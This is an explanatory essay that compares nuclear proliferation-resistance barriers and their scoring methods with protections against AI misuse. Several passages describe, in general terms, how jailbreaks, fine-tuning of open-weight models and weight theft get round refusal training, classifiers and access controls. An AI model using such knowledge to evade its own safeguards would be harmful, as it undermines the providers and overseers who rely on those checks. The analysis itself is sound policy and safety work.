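# Intrinsic and extrinsic barriers to the misuse of AI models

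## What intrinsic and extrinsic barriers are, in nuclear power and in AI

An intrinsic barrier to misuse is an obstacle that is part of the dangerous thing itself and goes wherever it goes. An extrinsic barrier is an obstacle that people or institutions around the thing must maintain. The terms come from nuclear engineering, where they describe the obstacles between a country's civilian power programme and a bomb. They also fit AI models, which can help with both drug design and cyberattacks. Developers use several quite different methods to allow uses like drug design while preventing cyberattacks.

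The spent fuel in a nuclear power station's storage pond has both an intrinsic and an extrinsic barrier to misuse. The fuel contains plutonium, a bomb material, mixed with fission products that make it intensely hot and radioactive. The heat and radiation are an intrinsic barrier because nobody has to do anything to keep them in place. A government that wanted the plutonium would have to remove the fuel in heavily shielded casks and process it behind massive shielding with remotely operated equipment. That would take months at best, according to Bragin, Carlson and Leslie in *Building Proliferation-Resistance into the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*.

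The other obstacle is inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). An inspector stands over the pond with a viewing device, looks for the blue glow that spent fuel gives off under water, and checks that the plant holds as much fuel as its operator reported, which can mean checking thousands of fuel assemblies. *A day in the life of a safeguards inspector* (Henriques, 2016) reports that the IAEA employed about 385 inspectors, who had made 2,118 inspections the year before. If the inspections stopped, this barrier would be gone, while the radiation would fade only over decades.

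### Proliferation resistance

Intrinsic and extrinsic barriers in nuclear power are meant to provide proliferation resistance. In October 2002, experts at an IAEA meeting in Como, Italy, defined this as the degree to which a nuclear energy system hinders a state from acquiring nuclear explosives through "diversion or undeclared production of nuclear material" or misuse of the technology. Diversion means taking declared material out of civilian use, and undeclared production means making such material without telling inspectors. *Updating and Enhancing the INPRO Proliferation Resistance Methodology for Better Sustainability Assessments* (Scherer, Ardhammar and colleagues, 2023) keeps this definition in its description of the IAEA's revised manual for assessing nuclear energy systems.

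Proliferation resistance has two components. In the 2002 wording quoted in *Nuclear Proliferation*, intrinsic features "result from the technical design of nuclear energy systems", and extrinsic measures come from "States' decisions and undertakings". Scherer and colleagues include among the extrinsic measures treaties, agreements between exporting and importing states, legal and commercial controls on access to material, inspections, security forces and arrangements for dealing with violations. The IAEA's *INPRO Collaborative Project* (2012) gives the dilution of plutonium with fission products as a typical intrinsic feature, and IAEA safeguards, the agency's system of accounting and inspections, as a typical extrinsic measure.

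Under the 2002 wording, intrinsic features include design choices whose main use is to make extrinsic measures easier. For example, if a reactor opens only for refuelling, inspectors can seal it, train a camera on it, and be fairly confident that nobody has taken out unreported material. The seals and cameras are hardware, but they are extrinsic because somebody has to install them, read them and act on the result. A technical measure can therefore be extrinsic, which matters a good deal when the measures are software.

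The IAEA's basic principle is that a system needs both intrinsic and extrinsic barriers and that "neither can be considered sufficient by itself". Part of the reason is timing. Bragin and colleagues estimate that a state could in theory turn fresh highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium into weapon parts in a matter of days, so inspectors generally visited large stocks of these materials every month or every two weeks. Spent fuel would take months to process, and inspectors generally visited it every three months. The spent fuel's radiation delays a determined government long enough to give inspectors a chance to notice and other countries time to respond.

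Some engineers have hoped for more from intrinsic barriers. In *Technological Opportunities to Increase the Proliferation Resistance of Global Civilian Nuclear Power* (2000), NERAC, an advisory committee to the US Department of Energy, raised the prospect that technical barriers would prove more stable than institutions, "which can change in time". A committee of the US National Academies was less hopeful, and held that no fuel cycle is proliferation-proof and that a highly motivated, technically capable state can get past any barriers designers put in.

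### Models, weights and four protections

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, produces text by running its input through a long calculation. The calculation uses billions of numbers, called weights. A computer adjusts the weights gradually during training, and they hold what the model has learned. They are stored in an ordinary file, and anyone with that file and enough computing power can run the model and change it. The usual way to change a finished model is fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller set of data. Someone might fine-tune a model to make it better at reading hospital case notes, or more useful for building a weapon.

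Developers offer their models in two ways. A hosted model stays on the provider's servers, and users send requests and receive answers without access to the weights. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, and the developer has no control over a copy once it is downloaded. The distinction is slightly blurred because some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model through the provider's interface.

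Developers have four main protections against misuse. One is refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, either by having it imitate sample refusals or by rewarding the answers that human or AI judges prefer. The underlying knowledge stays in the weights, and a specially crafted prompt, called a "jailbreak", can sometimes bring it out.

Unlearning removes chosen knowledge or abilities, such as detailed virology, from a trained model. Data filtering, a related method, leaves the chosen material out of the training data so that the model never learns it.

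Weight security protects the weights of a hosted model from theft. It does not affect what the model does for its ordinary users.

Access controls are the measures a provider uses to limit who may use a hosted model and for what. They include identity checks, account bans, and classifiers, which are separate programs that screen each request and answer.

### Sorting the four

These protections can be sorted by whether they remain when someone copies the weights to another computer, and by whether someone must keep acting for them to work.

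| Protection | Travels with a copied file? | Must someone keep acting? | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Yes | No, though a provider may keep updating it | Intrinsic |
| Unlearning and data filtering | Yes | No | Intrinsic |
| Weight security | No | Yes | Extrinsic |
| Access controls | No | Yes | Extrinsic |

Like the inspector's camera, a classifier is an extrinsic barrier, however sophisticated it is. It is often an AI model itself, but its weights are in a separate file on the provider's server, so a thief who copies only the main model does not get the classifier.

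The qualification in the table's first row comes from a realistic plan for protecting an AI assistant. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes the safeguards a hypothetical developer might use: refusal training, identity checks, classifiers, account bans backed by reports to the police, cash rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and daily patching. Of these, only refusal training lies in the assistant's weights. Every 24 hours, the developer adds newly found jailbreaks to the training data and updates both the assistant and the classifiers, so an extrinsic routine renews an intrinsic barrier. A stolen or downloaded copy keeps the refusals it had when it was taken but gets no more patches, so its refusal training is likely to be weaker than the hosted model's.

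Refusal training is also awkward to classify because it counts as intrinsic on both questions, yet leaves the dangerous capability in the file. In an appendix, Clymer and colleagues divide protections into those that gate capabilities, by keeping users from reaching them, and those that shape capabilities, so that the model lacks the harmful knowledge. They class refusal training as gating, along with monitoring and identity checks, and they class unlearning and the curation of training data as shaping.

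Spent fuel suggests that this classification is not a mistake. The plutonium is still there too, and radiation from the fission products only makes it hard to get at, yet nuclear engineers count that radiation as an intrinsic barrier. Fresh fuel for an ordinary reactor is the nuclear counterpart to a model that lacks a capability. Bragin and colleagues put its content of uranium-235, the isotope a bomb needs, at 3 to 5%, compared with 93% or more in weapons-grade uranium. The bomb material is absent, and someone would have to make it in an enrichment plant. Both obstacles are intrinsic, and a would-be bomb-maker cares about how much work each takes to overcome.

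For AI models the corresponding quantity is tamper resistance, meaning how much data, computation and skill it takes to undo an intrinsic barrier by altering the weights. A barrier labelled "shaping" may have little of it, and Clymer and colleagues themselves call current unlearning methods fragile. So an assessor has to ask where a barrier lies, because that determines whether someone who steals or downloads the model faces it at all. The assessor then has to ask separately whether the model still has the capability and how hard it is to recover.

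A finer sorting that keeps both questions in view is the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), which an association of AI developers drew up for biological threats. It divides protections by function and again by level. There are five functions:

- capability limitation, which includes data filtering and unlearning;
- behavioral alignment, which includes refusal training;
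- detection and intervention, the home of classifiers and abuse monitoring;
- access control, such as staged release, blocks on sanctioned countries and identity checks;
- support for outside defences, for example the firms that screen orders for synthetic DNA.

The three levels are the model, the system around it and society at large. Model-level techniques change the model's parameters and system-level techniques don't, which is almost the same as the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic barriers. Classifying by function then separates refusal training from unlearning, much as Clymer and colleagues do. The Forum observes that safety training changes surface behaviour "without altering underlying model capabilities". The boundary between detection and access control is less clear. One technique, "context-aware access control", restricts capabilities according to who the user is but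 is listed under monitoring. This doesn't affect how the two questions sort the techniques, since both functions depend on the provider continuing to act, and the term "access controls" can cover both.

Clymer and colleagues leave weight security out of their division, and the Forum expressly excludes protecting the models themselves from compromise. That is a large omission for a hosted model, because someone who steals the weights escapes every identity check and classifier. Nuclear practice has a similar gap. Scherer, Bojja and colleagues, in *Application of INPRO Methodology to Fast Reactors and Associated Fuel Cycles*, treat an attempt by a non-state group to get nuclear material as a matter of security, outside proliferation resistance, even though they list security forces among the extrinsic measures. The two questions apply to weight security without an exception, because guards,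 locks and limits on staff access do not travel with a copied file and stop working when people stop attending to them.

### Where the nuclear comparison strains

The largest difference between nuclear power and AI is that models can be copied. Fission depends on rare materials and complex infrastructure, while AI models spread cheaply once their weights are released, according to *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025). A government that has reprocessed one tonne of spent fuel faces the same radiation with the next tonne, but an intrinsic barrier in a model has to fail only once. After one skilled person has stripped the refusals from an open-weight model, they can post the altered file, and everyone who downloads it can use it without that skill.

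An inspector can discover that a fuel assembly is missing by counting the assemblies in the storage pond. Counting can't reveal the theft of model weights, because copying a file leaves the original in place, so weight security has to prevent or detect the copying itself. Delay is also less useful in AI. The months that radiation adds to a weapons programme are useful because inspectors are monitoring the pond. Nobody inspects the private computer on which a person fine-tunes a downloaded model, so that person can take as long as the job requires.

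The Como definition concerns states, while much of the worry about AI misuse concerns individuals. According to Scherer and colleagues, a state that wants a bomb needs nuclear material, technology, specialised knowledge and time. It may have a national budget to spend on them. The attacker Clymer and colleagues consider is a novice with little or no experience in the field and less than $30,000. A barrier that would barely slow a government may stop such a person altogether. Governments still matter for AI misuse, because they have the best means of stealing model weights. It therefore makes little sense to call an AI barrier strong or weak without saying against whom.

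Finally, the comparison is strained because AI is general-purpose. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024), an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argues that a hard line separates peaceful from military nuclear work, because a power station can run without bomb-grade enrichment or reprocessing. This is a little overstated, since fast reactors with closed fuel cycles rely on reprocessing for civilian ends, and Scherer and colleagues treat them as a special concern for that reason. Still, the line is much less clear in AI, where a system that helps scientists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin, and no separate "mode" divides the two uses. Intrinsic barriers therefore tend to remove useful capabilities along with dangerous ones. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of pathogen research, which a model needs for work on vaccines but which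 could also help someone modify a dangerous pathogen. If a developer filters it out, the model becomes less capable of both.

### Objections to the analogy

Most writers who apply nuclear ideas to AI want to borrow institutions. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) starts from the Nonproliferation Treaty and proposes that states restrict what rogue actors can do by controlling chips, securing research and model weights, and making models controllable. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), "non-proliferation" in AI governance typically means measures such as export controls on chips. The paper also considers extending the idea to algorithms and data, and cites the American rule that nuclear weapon designs are secret by default.

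Critics think nuclear institutions will not transfer to AI. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that the nuclear regime is in essence an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody can get without them. Plutonium and enriched uranium meet that condition. Advanced chips come closest in AI, since one Taiwanese company dominates their manufacture, but smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers into China, and better algorithms can make up for some of the missing hardware. The commentary adds that a country either has the bomb or does not, whereas the strategic value of AI rises by degrees. It recommends ordinary standards bodies, such as those for aviation and telecommunications, over an "IAEA for AI".

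Klyman and Piliero accept more of the analogy. Both technologies need finite physical inputs, and by their account the United States and China hold more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for AI. But they count 51 notable models from companies in 2023 and two from governments, so there is no small group of states that could strike a bargain. Once a model is openly released, very little can stop it from spreading, and fine-tuning removes its guardrails easily and cheaply. They prefer agreements on behaviour, modelled on the US–Soviet accord about incidents at sea, to an attempt to restrict the technology itself.

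These are serious objections to a treaty regime for AI, but sorting barriers doesn't require a treaty, a scarce input, inspectors or agreement between great powers. For any existing model, one can ask whether a barrier stays with the model file when it is copied, and how much work it takes to undo. The nuclear field's way of questioning barriers carries over to AI, as do its attempts to grade the answers.

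Some of the critics' claims are judgements about particular barriers, and sorting the barriers into intrinsic and extrinsic helps to test them. Klyman and Piliero overreach when they conclude from the ease of fine-tuning that even companies that keep their models closed can offer few assurances. To fine-tune the refusals out of a hosted model, an attacker needs either the weights, which are protected by weight security, or a fine-tuning service from the provider, which is protected by access controls. Either barrier may fail, but they need to show that it does. An open-weight model has neither barrier, so the claim about fine-tuning applies to it directly.

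The point about substitutes is harder to answer. If freely available models come close enough to the best ones, a possibility that the AI Frontiers commentary raises, an attacker has little reason to try to bypass the protections on a well-protected model. The Frontier Model Forum similarly warns that protections on proprietary models may become obsolete after other developers train equally capable models without any. Nuclear assessments have a similar limit. The IAEA's method covers only declared facilities, so a country whose power stations meet every criterion could still have a secret enrichment plant.

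## Scoring the barriers of a nuclear fuel cycle

The most influential attempt to grade the barriers in civilian nuclear power began in 1999, when the US Department of Energy and its advisory committee, NERAC, set up a 16-person task force to look for technical ways of making nuclear power more proliferation-resistant. The task force became known as TOPS, a rough acronym of its report's title. Its members came from American laboratories and universities, nuclear organisations in France and Japan, and an environmental group. NERAC had a final draft by October 2000 and issued the finished report in January 2001.

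Two large reviews in the 1970s had left the subject unsettled. An American review concluded that ordinary reactors whose spent fuel goes into storage resist proliferation better than systems that handle highly enriched uranium or pure plutonium. An international review involving more than 60 countries and organisations found no system inherently better than the others, and concluded that institutions would probably matter more than technology. TOPS wanted a standard method that designers could apply to any reactor and its fuel cycle, the whole chain from mining uranium to disposing of the waste.

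At its first meeting, in November 1999, the task force decided it needed measurable quantities for this. But it settled for verbal descriptions, which it called attributes, because it had little time and good quantities were hard to define. In an annex, NERAC warned that the framework "cannot be used to quantitatively score or rank technologies" and that it assigned no weights to the attributes. An assessor could say that one reactor's spent fuel was more radioactive than another's, but not whether the extra radiation made up for a less secure building.

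### The seven steps

The method has seven steps. The storage pond for spent fuel, which has both radiation and inspectors to protect it, can illustrate them.

1. Divide the fuel cycle into phases in which someone might divert material. The pond is one phase, and enrichment, fuel fabrication and transport are others.
2. Identify the main ways to misuse each phase. The state that owns the pond might secretly remove fuel, or a terrorist group might try to steal it.
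3. Specify the intrinsic barriers in each phase. At the pond these include the fuel's radiation and the weight of the fuel assemblies.
4. Describe the likely proliferators and what they can do. An industrial state may have a reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from spent fuel chemically. A terrorist group almost certainly does not.
5. Estimate how much each barrier, intrinsic or extrinsic, would hinder each proliferator. Radiation does little to stop the industrial state and a great deal to stop the group.
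6. Name the extrinsic barriers needed where the intrinsic ones are weak. Because radiation will not stop the industrial state, the pond needs inspections and cameras.
7. Recommend research to check or strengthen the barriers. The task force's own list includes ways to confirm remotely that a stored fuel assembly is still in place and intact.

In the sixth step, the extrinsic barriers must make up for whatever the intrinsic ones lack. According to NERAC, the two together have to meet a set standard, and the more complete the intrinsic barriers are, the less intensive and costly the extrinsic ones need to be. Setting the standard is a political decision that the method doesn't help with. The task force also defined institutions narrowly, concentrating on IAEA safeguards and leaving out larger changes, such as international ownership of enrichment plants.

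TOPS looked at a second method, which starts with the extrinsic barriers. The United States was developing it to help the IAEA choose between packages of inspection measures. An analyst lists the ways a state could acquire bomb material and conceal what it was doing. For each way, the analyst checks whether any measure in the package could detect the attempt, estimates in words how likely detection is, and works out the cost. If no measure covers one of the ways, the results show the gap. NERAC thought the two methods might come to complement each other.

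### The eleven barriers

The task force named eleven intrinsic barriers. Five are material barriers, which come from the nuclear material itself, and six are technical barriers, which come from the facilities and processes. The task force rated how important each barrier is against four kinds of proliferator, and the table shows the ratings for three of them.

| Barrier | How it hinders a proliferator | Advanced state acting openly | Less advanced state acting secretly | Group that is not a state |
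|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Material** | | | | |
| Isotopic | The mix of isotopes is poor for a weapon | Moderate | Moderate to high | High |
| Chemical | The useful element needs separating from other substances | Very low | Moderate to high | High |
| Radiological | Radiation endangers anyone who handles the material | Very low | Moderate | High |
| Mass and bulk | The material is heavy or awkward to move | Very low | Low | Moderate |
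| Detectability | Instruments can pick up the material | Not applicable | Moderate | High |
| **Technical** | | | | |
| Facility unattractiveness | The plant is hard to turn to weapons work | Moderate | High | Very low |
| Facility accessibility | The material is hard to reach inside the plant | Very low | Low | Moderate |
| Available mass | The site holds little usable material | Moderate | High | High |
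| Detectability of diversion | Missing material is easy to notice | Very low | Moderate | Moderate |
| Skills, expertise and knowledge | The work needs specialists | Low | Moderate | Moderate |
| Time | Getting hold of the material takes long | Very low | Moderate | High |

Against an advanced state, no barrier is rated above "moderate", even if the state acts secretly. Against a non-state group, six of the eleven are rated "high". Facility unattractiveness is rated lower against a non-state group than against a less advanced state, presumably because thieves have no use for an enrichment plant, while a less advanced state might be able to convert one.

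Detectability of diversion is one of the design features that mainly make inspection easier, because inspectors can track large, numbered pieces more easily than a powder or a liquid.

### The verdict of TOPS on its own method

The task force tried out the method at a meeting in Chicago in June 2000. Reactor developers, who had volunteered at short notice, applied it to light water reactors (the most common kind) with and without reprocessing, to a fast reactor whose recycling never separates pure plutonium, to small reactors with long-lived cores, and to two kinds of gas-cooled reactor. The assessments varied in how complete they were and how closely they followed the instructions, so the task force could not use them to compare the designs.

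NERAC concluded that the method's value as an assessment tool "was not clearly demonstrated". Most of the findings supported what experts already believed. NERAC still thought the method might become useful with more work, and the exercise did identify three weak points: enrichment plants, which an operator might secretly modify; repositories, where the spent fuel's radiation dies away over decades; and reactors into which an operator might slip undeclared material to make plutonium. Another practical lesson was that designers could strengthen extrinsic barriers by considering proliferation earlier. They had usually waited until the basic design was finished, but if they chose the camera positions while laying out the plant, the cameras could cover every movement of fuel.

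Despite the verdict, NERAC wanted most of the money it requested to go to intrinsic barriers. It asked for at least $25 million for the 2002 financial year, with $15–18 million for intrinsic barriers, $5–8 million for extrinsic ones and perhaps $2 million for better assessment methods. It favoured intrinsic barriers partly because it hoped they would prove more stable than institutions. Governments can leave treaties or refuse to admit inspectors, and guards can go unpaid. At the time, theft of bomb material from the former Soviet Union was an urgent worry.

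NERAC's own findings only partly justify the hope. Uranium does not become more enriched in storage, but the radiation from spent fuel fades, and a modified enrichment plant can bypass the barrier of low enrichment. NERAC accepted that institutions would remain central. It also expected the choice of civilian technology to have only a modest effect on the spread of nuclear weapons, because states that wanted them had generally set up dedicated military programmes.

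### Turning judgements into numbers

Most of the later scoring methods were responses to TOPS. The US National Research Council's *Improving the Assessment of the Proliferation Risk of Nuclear Fuel Cycles* (2013) reviews five of them alongside TOPS. The methods differ in what they score and how far they combine the results.

The Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA) followed TOPS most closely. It wanted to compare designs for commercial fast reactors and considered the threats of secret diversion by a state and theft by a smaller group. Experts graded most of the barriers, and the agency converted the grades to a common numerical scale. It then presented a chart for each barrier and, according to the National Research Council, did not try to combine the results into a single score.

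French ministries, research bodies and nuclear companies took that further step with SAPRA, the Simplified Approach for Proliferation Resistance Assessment. SAPRA divides bomb-making into four stages: diverting the material, transporting it, transforming it into a usable form and building the weapon. It also adds institutional barriers to the material and technical ones. Metcalf (2009) describes the scoring in *New Tool for Proliferation Resistance Evaluation*, a master's thesis at Texas A&M University. A panel of experts marks each barrier from 0 (no barrier) to 4 (extremely resistant). The analyst adds up the marks for each stage and divides by the maximum possible total. A stage with three barriers marked 4, 2 and 0 gets 6 out of 12, or 0.5. The overall score is the average of the four stage scores.

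Charlton, LeBouf and colleagues (2007) at Texas A&M developed a method to assess how effective nuclear safeguards are at fuel cycle facilities, so that technologies could be chosen partly for how well they deter proliferation. The method uses utility functions, which convert properties of the material or plant into scores between 0 and 1. These properties include the share of certain plutonium isotopes and the uncertainty in measuring how much material is present. The method weights the scores and combines them into a value for each process in the fuel cycle. It then combines these values into one "nuclear security measure", where 0 means complete vulnerability and 1 means that the system is proliferation-proof. The original version has 14 properties and follows the material from its entry into the fuel cycle to its disposal.

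A utility function from Metcalf's later version shows how this works. It scores a facility by how much material it holds, on the reasoning that protection per bomb's worth of material is greater where there is little of it. The unit is the IAEA's "significant quantity", the amount from which the agency cannot exclude the possibility of someone making a weapon. If a facility holds *n* of these, its score *u* is:

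- *u* = 1 − *n*/50, when *n* is below 20;
- *u* = 0.6 × (1 − (*n* − 20)/180), when *n* is between 20 and 200;
- *u* = 0, when *n* is above 200.

A small shielded laboratory with 5 significant quantities scores 0.9, and a large reprocessing plant with 100 scores 0.33. Two analysts with the same inventory will always get the same score, which a panel cannot guarantee. The method still depends on judgement, because somebody decided that the score should reach zero at 200 rather than 500, and Metcalf acknowledges that one analyst or a small group chose all the functions.

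Sandia National Laboratories, in the United States, developed RIPA (Risk-Informed Proliferation Analysis) to address some weaknesses in TOPS. RIPA starts from routes to a weapon rather than a list of barriers. An analyst diagrams the steps that a proliferator must complete, builds scenarios from the diagram, and estimates measures such as each scenario's time, cost, chance of success and chance of escaping detection. Sandia wanted experts to be able to analyse each part of the problem separately and reuse the results. RIPA produces a value for each measure and a single overall figure.

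The Generation IV International Forum, through which several countries cooperate on new reactor designs, began work on another method in 2002. This method, Proliferation Resistance and Physical Protection (PR&PP), also follows routes. Analysts define the threats to a nuclear energy system, work out how the system would respond to each and assess the outcome. For proliferation by a state they use six measures:

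- the technical difficulty of the route;
- its cost to the proliferator;
- the time it takes;
- the type of nuclear material that the proliferator ends up with, since some types are better for weapons;
- the probability that inspectors detect the attempt;
- the cost of the safeguards needed to detect it.

PR&PP analysts rank the alternatives or give a table of high, medium and low ratings, and do not merge the six measures into one score. The first four measures mostly concern what the proliferator has to do, and the last two concern the inspectors. Keeping the measures separate lets a reader distinguish a fast, cheap route that inspectors would almost certainly notice from a slow, expensive one that they would probably miss. If both routes had the same single score, the reader could not see that better inspection would help much more against the second.

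American laboratories are still working on methods like TOPS. At an IAEA meeting in August 2025, Chirayath, Chamberlin and colleagues presented one that uses intrinsic attributes to improve advanced reactor designs (*Proliferation Resistance Assessment Methodology*, 2025). *Assessing a Proliferation Resistance Methodology* describes a trial on four advanced designs, with a large light water reactor as the benchmark. TOPS also used the light water reactor for comparison.

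### What IAEA safeguards add to a score

Metcalf's thesis includes a direct attempt to quantify the extrinsic share of proliferation resistance. His tool, PRAETOR, combines 63 attributes under broader headings, such as the difficulty of handling the material. These headings feed into SAPRA's four stages, which give the final score. The weights came from a survey of 33 people, 11 of them non-proliferation specialists. PRAETOR has separate settings for risk-seeking and risk-averse proliferators.

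Metcalf first checked the tool on four cases that experts would rank in the same order, all without IAEA safeguards. Using the specialists' weights, the tool produced the following scores.

| What the proliferator diverts | Risk-seeking | Risk-averse |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal of ideal quality for a weapon | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| Material from a plant that reprocesses light water reactor fuel | 0.14 | 0.41 |
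| Natural uranium from a mine | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Fuel from inside a running reactor | 0.29 | 0.64 |

The scores were in the expected order. Metcalf then repeated the test with deliberately wrong weights that put nearly all the emphasis on building the weapon. Against a risk-seeking proliferator, natural uranium's score fell to 0.04 and the plutonium metal's rose to 0.19, although the materials themselves were unchanged. Those scores imply that losing ore that still needs enriching is more worrying than losing plutonium that is ready for use.

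The main test concerned fast breeder reactors, which can produce more plutonium than they consume. In each scenario, a proliferator diverts one significant quantity from some point in the fuel cycle and trucks it to a small hidden reprocessing plant. Metcalf scored the scenarios twice, once without IAEA safeguards and once with the full set, including the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider powers. Safeguards raised the score by at least 55% against a risk-seeking proliferator and by 35% against a risk-averse one.

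Changes to the fuel mostly mattered less than safeguards. Metcalf had expected thorium to help because its products emit strong gamma radiation, which makes the material harder to handle and easier to detect. Mixing thorium evenly through the fuel raised the score by less than he had hoped, and keeping it in separate pins lowered the score for spent fuel. Fresh fuel, which is rich in plutonium and emits very little radiation, differed from the other materials by about as much as the effect of safeguards. With safeguards in place, most points in the breeder's fuel cycle scored about as well as a reprocessing plant for light water reactor fuel, but fresh fuel still scored much lower. Metcalf suggested adding isotopes that emit more heat and neutrons as an intrinsic remedy, and closer surveillance as an extrinsic one.

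These percentages depend on the weights and on Metcalf's assumptions about safeguards. To represent safeguards, Metcalf raised the score for whether the Additional Protocol was in force from 0 to 1, raised the score for the probability that accounting would reveal the diversion from 0 to 0.75, and assumed monthly measurements of the material where before there had been none. The specialists in the survey had also given material accounting a high weight. The result therefore shows how much safeguards matter in PRAETOR if they work about as well as Metcalf assumed. The scale has no units, so a score that is 55% higher does not mean that a bomb takes 55% more work.

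The individual scores are also hard to reconcile with the percentages. In a separate sensitivity test of the tool, Metcalf used 0.665 for fresh breeder fuel without safeguards and 0.824 for spent breeder fuel with all of them. The second case has better-protected material as well as inspectors, but its score is only 24% higher. Safeguards probably do have a large effect in the model, but the exact figures deserve little weight.

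### A worked score

Most of these scores are weighted averages. The assessor gives each barrier a value, multiplies it by the barrier's weight, adds up the results and divides by the sum of the weights. The National Research Council presents a TOPS-style example for an imaginary fuel cycle from which an advanced state secretly diverts material. Its ratings are random, so they illustrate the calculation but don't describe real plants.

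Suppose a low rating counts as 0, medium as 0.5 and high as 1. Two steps in the example, storing fresh fuel before it goes to the reactor and reprocessing spent fuel, then have the following scores.

| Barrier | Weight | Fresh-fuel storage | Weight × value | Reprocessing | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotopic | 0.2 | Low | 0 | Low | 0 |
| Chemical | 0.2 | Low | 0 | Medium | 0.10 |
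| Radiological | 0.4 | Low | 0 | High | 0.40 |
| Mass and bulk | 0.5 | Medium | 0.25 | Low | 0 |
| Detectability | 0.8 | Medium | 0.40 | Low | 0 |
| Facility access | 0.5 | High | 0.50 | Medium | 0.25 |
| Facility unattractiveness | 0.3 | High | 0.30 | Medium | 0.15 |
| Detectability of diversion | 0.2 | Medium | 0.10 | High | 0.20 |
| Technical capability | 0.8 | Medium | 0.40 | Low | 0 |
| Time | 0.2 | Medium | 0.10 | High | 0.20 |
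| **Total** | **4.1** | | **2.05** | | **1.30** |

Fresh-fuel storage scores 2.05 ÷ 4.1 = 0.50, and reprocessing scores 1.30 ÷ 4.1 = 0.32. Fresh-fuel storage appears safer only because of the weights. If all ten barriers have the same weight, both steps score 0.45. The scores also depend on the value given to "medium". If it counts as 0.3 and the weights stay equal, reprocessing scores 0.39 and fresh-fuel storage 0.35.

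### How an average hides a missing barrier

In the worked example, fresh-fuel storage gets the better score although its isotopic, chemical and radiological barriers are all low and would do little to stop anyone who got the fuel out of the building. The score doesn't show this because points for the building make up for the points missing for the material. With these weights, raising facility access from low to high adds 0.12 to a score, while losing the radiological barrier entirely subtracts only 0.10. A step rated high for detectability and technical capability, with nothing for the other eight barriers, would score 0.39, which is higher than the score for reprocessing, even though reprocessing has six barriers rated medium or high.

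Adding more barriers to be thorough makes the problem worse, because each gap becomes harder to see in the score. If ten barriers have equal weights, the complete absence of one can lower the score by at most 0.1. With 63, the limit is less than 0.02.

A strong barrier sometimes makes up for an absent one. If a thief has to get through a door and then open a safe, a very good safe may be enough even if the door is unlocked, and an average of the two barriers would understate the protection. But if a second safe with the same contents has a broken lock, the thief can open that one instead, and an average of the two safes would overstate the protection. Fuel cycles contain both arrangements. A proliferator has to complete all four of SAPRA's stages, so one nearly impossible stage might be enough to stop the attempt. But the proliferator can also choose where in the fuel cycle to take the material,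 and intense radiation around the spent fuel does not protect fresh fuel in another building. Averaging gives the same score for both arrangements, so it cannot be right for both.

Metcalf knew that simple averages have this weakness, and noted that an attribute can fall to zero with little effect on the result. PRAETOR uses averages in its lower tiers and a different formula at the top:

1 + *Ku* = (1 + *Kk*₁*u*₁) × (1 + *Kk*₂*u*₂) × …

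Here *u* is the overall score, *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the scores of the parts, *k*₁ and *k*₂ are their weights, and *K* is chosen so that full marks on every part give an overall score of 1. The weights must not add up to 1, because the formula would then become an average again.

If two parts have weights of 0.25 each, *K* is 8. When one part scores 1 and the other 0, the right-hand side is 3 × 1 and the overall score is 0.25. An average with equal weights would give 0.5, so the formula penalises a missing barrier more than an average does. With weights of 0.75 each, however, the overall score is 0.75, so the missing barrier lowers the score less than it would in an average. The score does not fall to zero in either case.

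Metcalf designed PRAETOR so that no single attribute could decide the score, which means that a single flaw cannot decide it either. He worried that assessors would otherwise rely on "redeeming qualities" and overlook a simple way round them. For example, an assembled bomb on the moon would be almost impossible to steal, and that obstacle alone could push its score close to 1 if the method allowed it.

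TOPS and PR&PP avoid the problem by keeping the ratings separate, but this leaves the reader with a table and no ranking. A reader who needs one number could use the lowest score among the places where a proliferator could take material, which would at least show whether any of them is unprotected.

The same arithmetic would overstate how well an AI model is protected. An assessor might give a hosted model full marks for refusal training, unlearning and access controls, and none for weight security. With equal weights, the model would score 0.75. But access controls do nothing against a thief who copies the weights, so a third of that score would come from a barrier that theft bypasses.

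## Why the nuclear scores disagreed and were rarely used

Two of the leading methods for scoring nuclear systems produced opposite results on reprocessing, and the officials meant to use the scores seldom did. A better formula would have fixed only part of these problems. Some of the causes were already visible in the late 1970s, when the two large reviews that preceded TOPS differed on whether anyone could usefully rank fuel cycles.

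### A ranking and a refusal to rank

The American review was the Nonproliferation Alternative Systems Assessment Program (NASAP), which drew on more than 50 studies by laboratories, companies and universities. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Nuclear Proliferation and Civilian Nuclear Power* (1980) describes the program's method. Assessors asked what resources a proliferator would need to abuse a fuel cycle, how long that would take, how likely detection was, and what consequences detection would have. They compared each fuel cycle with a benchmark, the "once-through" cycle, in which a light water reactor uses its fuel once and the spent fuel goes into storage.

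The once-through cycle did best, mainly because it never contains material ready for use in a weapon. Plutonium makes up less than 1% of its spent fuel and stays mixed with uranium and fission products.

NASAP gave this ranking in words rather than numbers. The U.S. Department of Energy wrote that there was no "proliferation-resistance index" and that the findings were not suited to "quantitative rankings", because many of the factors change over time and are hard to measure. The assessors also simplified the comparison by treating each fuel cycle as an isolated system and considering only a few representative proliferators.

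The countries in the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation (INFCE) declined to simplify in this way. Skjoldebrand's *The International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation* reports that 66 countries took part and that the working groups met 134 times. The countries had agreed beforehand that the study was technical and that its results would bind nobody. The European Commission's *International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation (INFCE)* (1980) gives their conclusion that no single judgement about the risks of different fuel cycles could hold both then and in the future, because the technologies were at different stages, countries had different parts of the cycle, and inspections and institutions would improve. They also concluded that even ranking the sensitive points within a cycle, such as enrichment plants and plutonium stores, would be "arbitrary".

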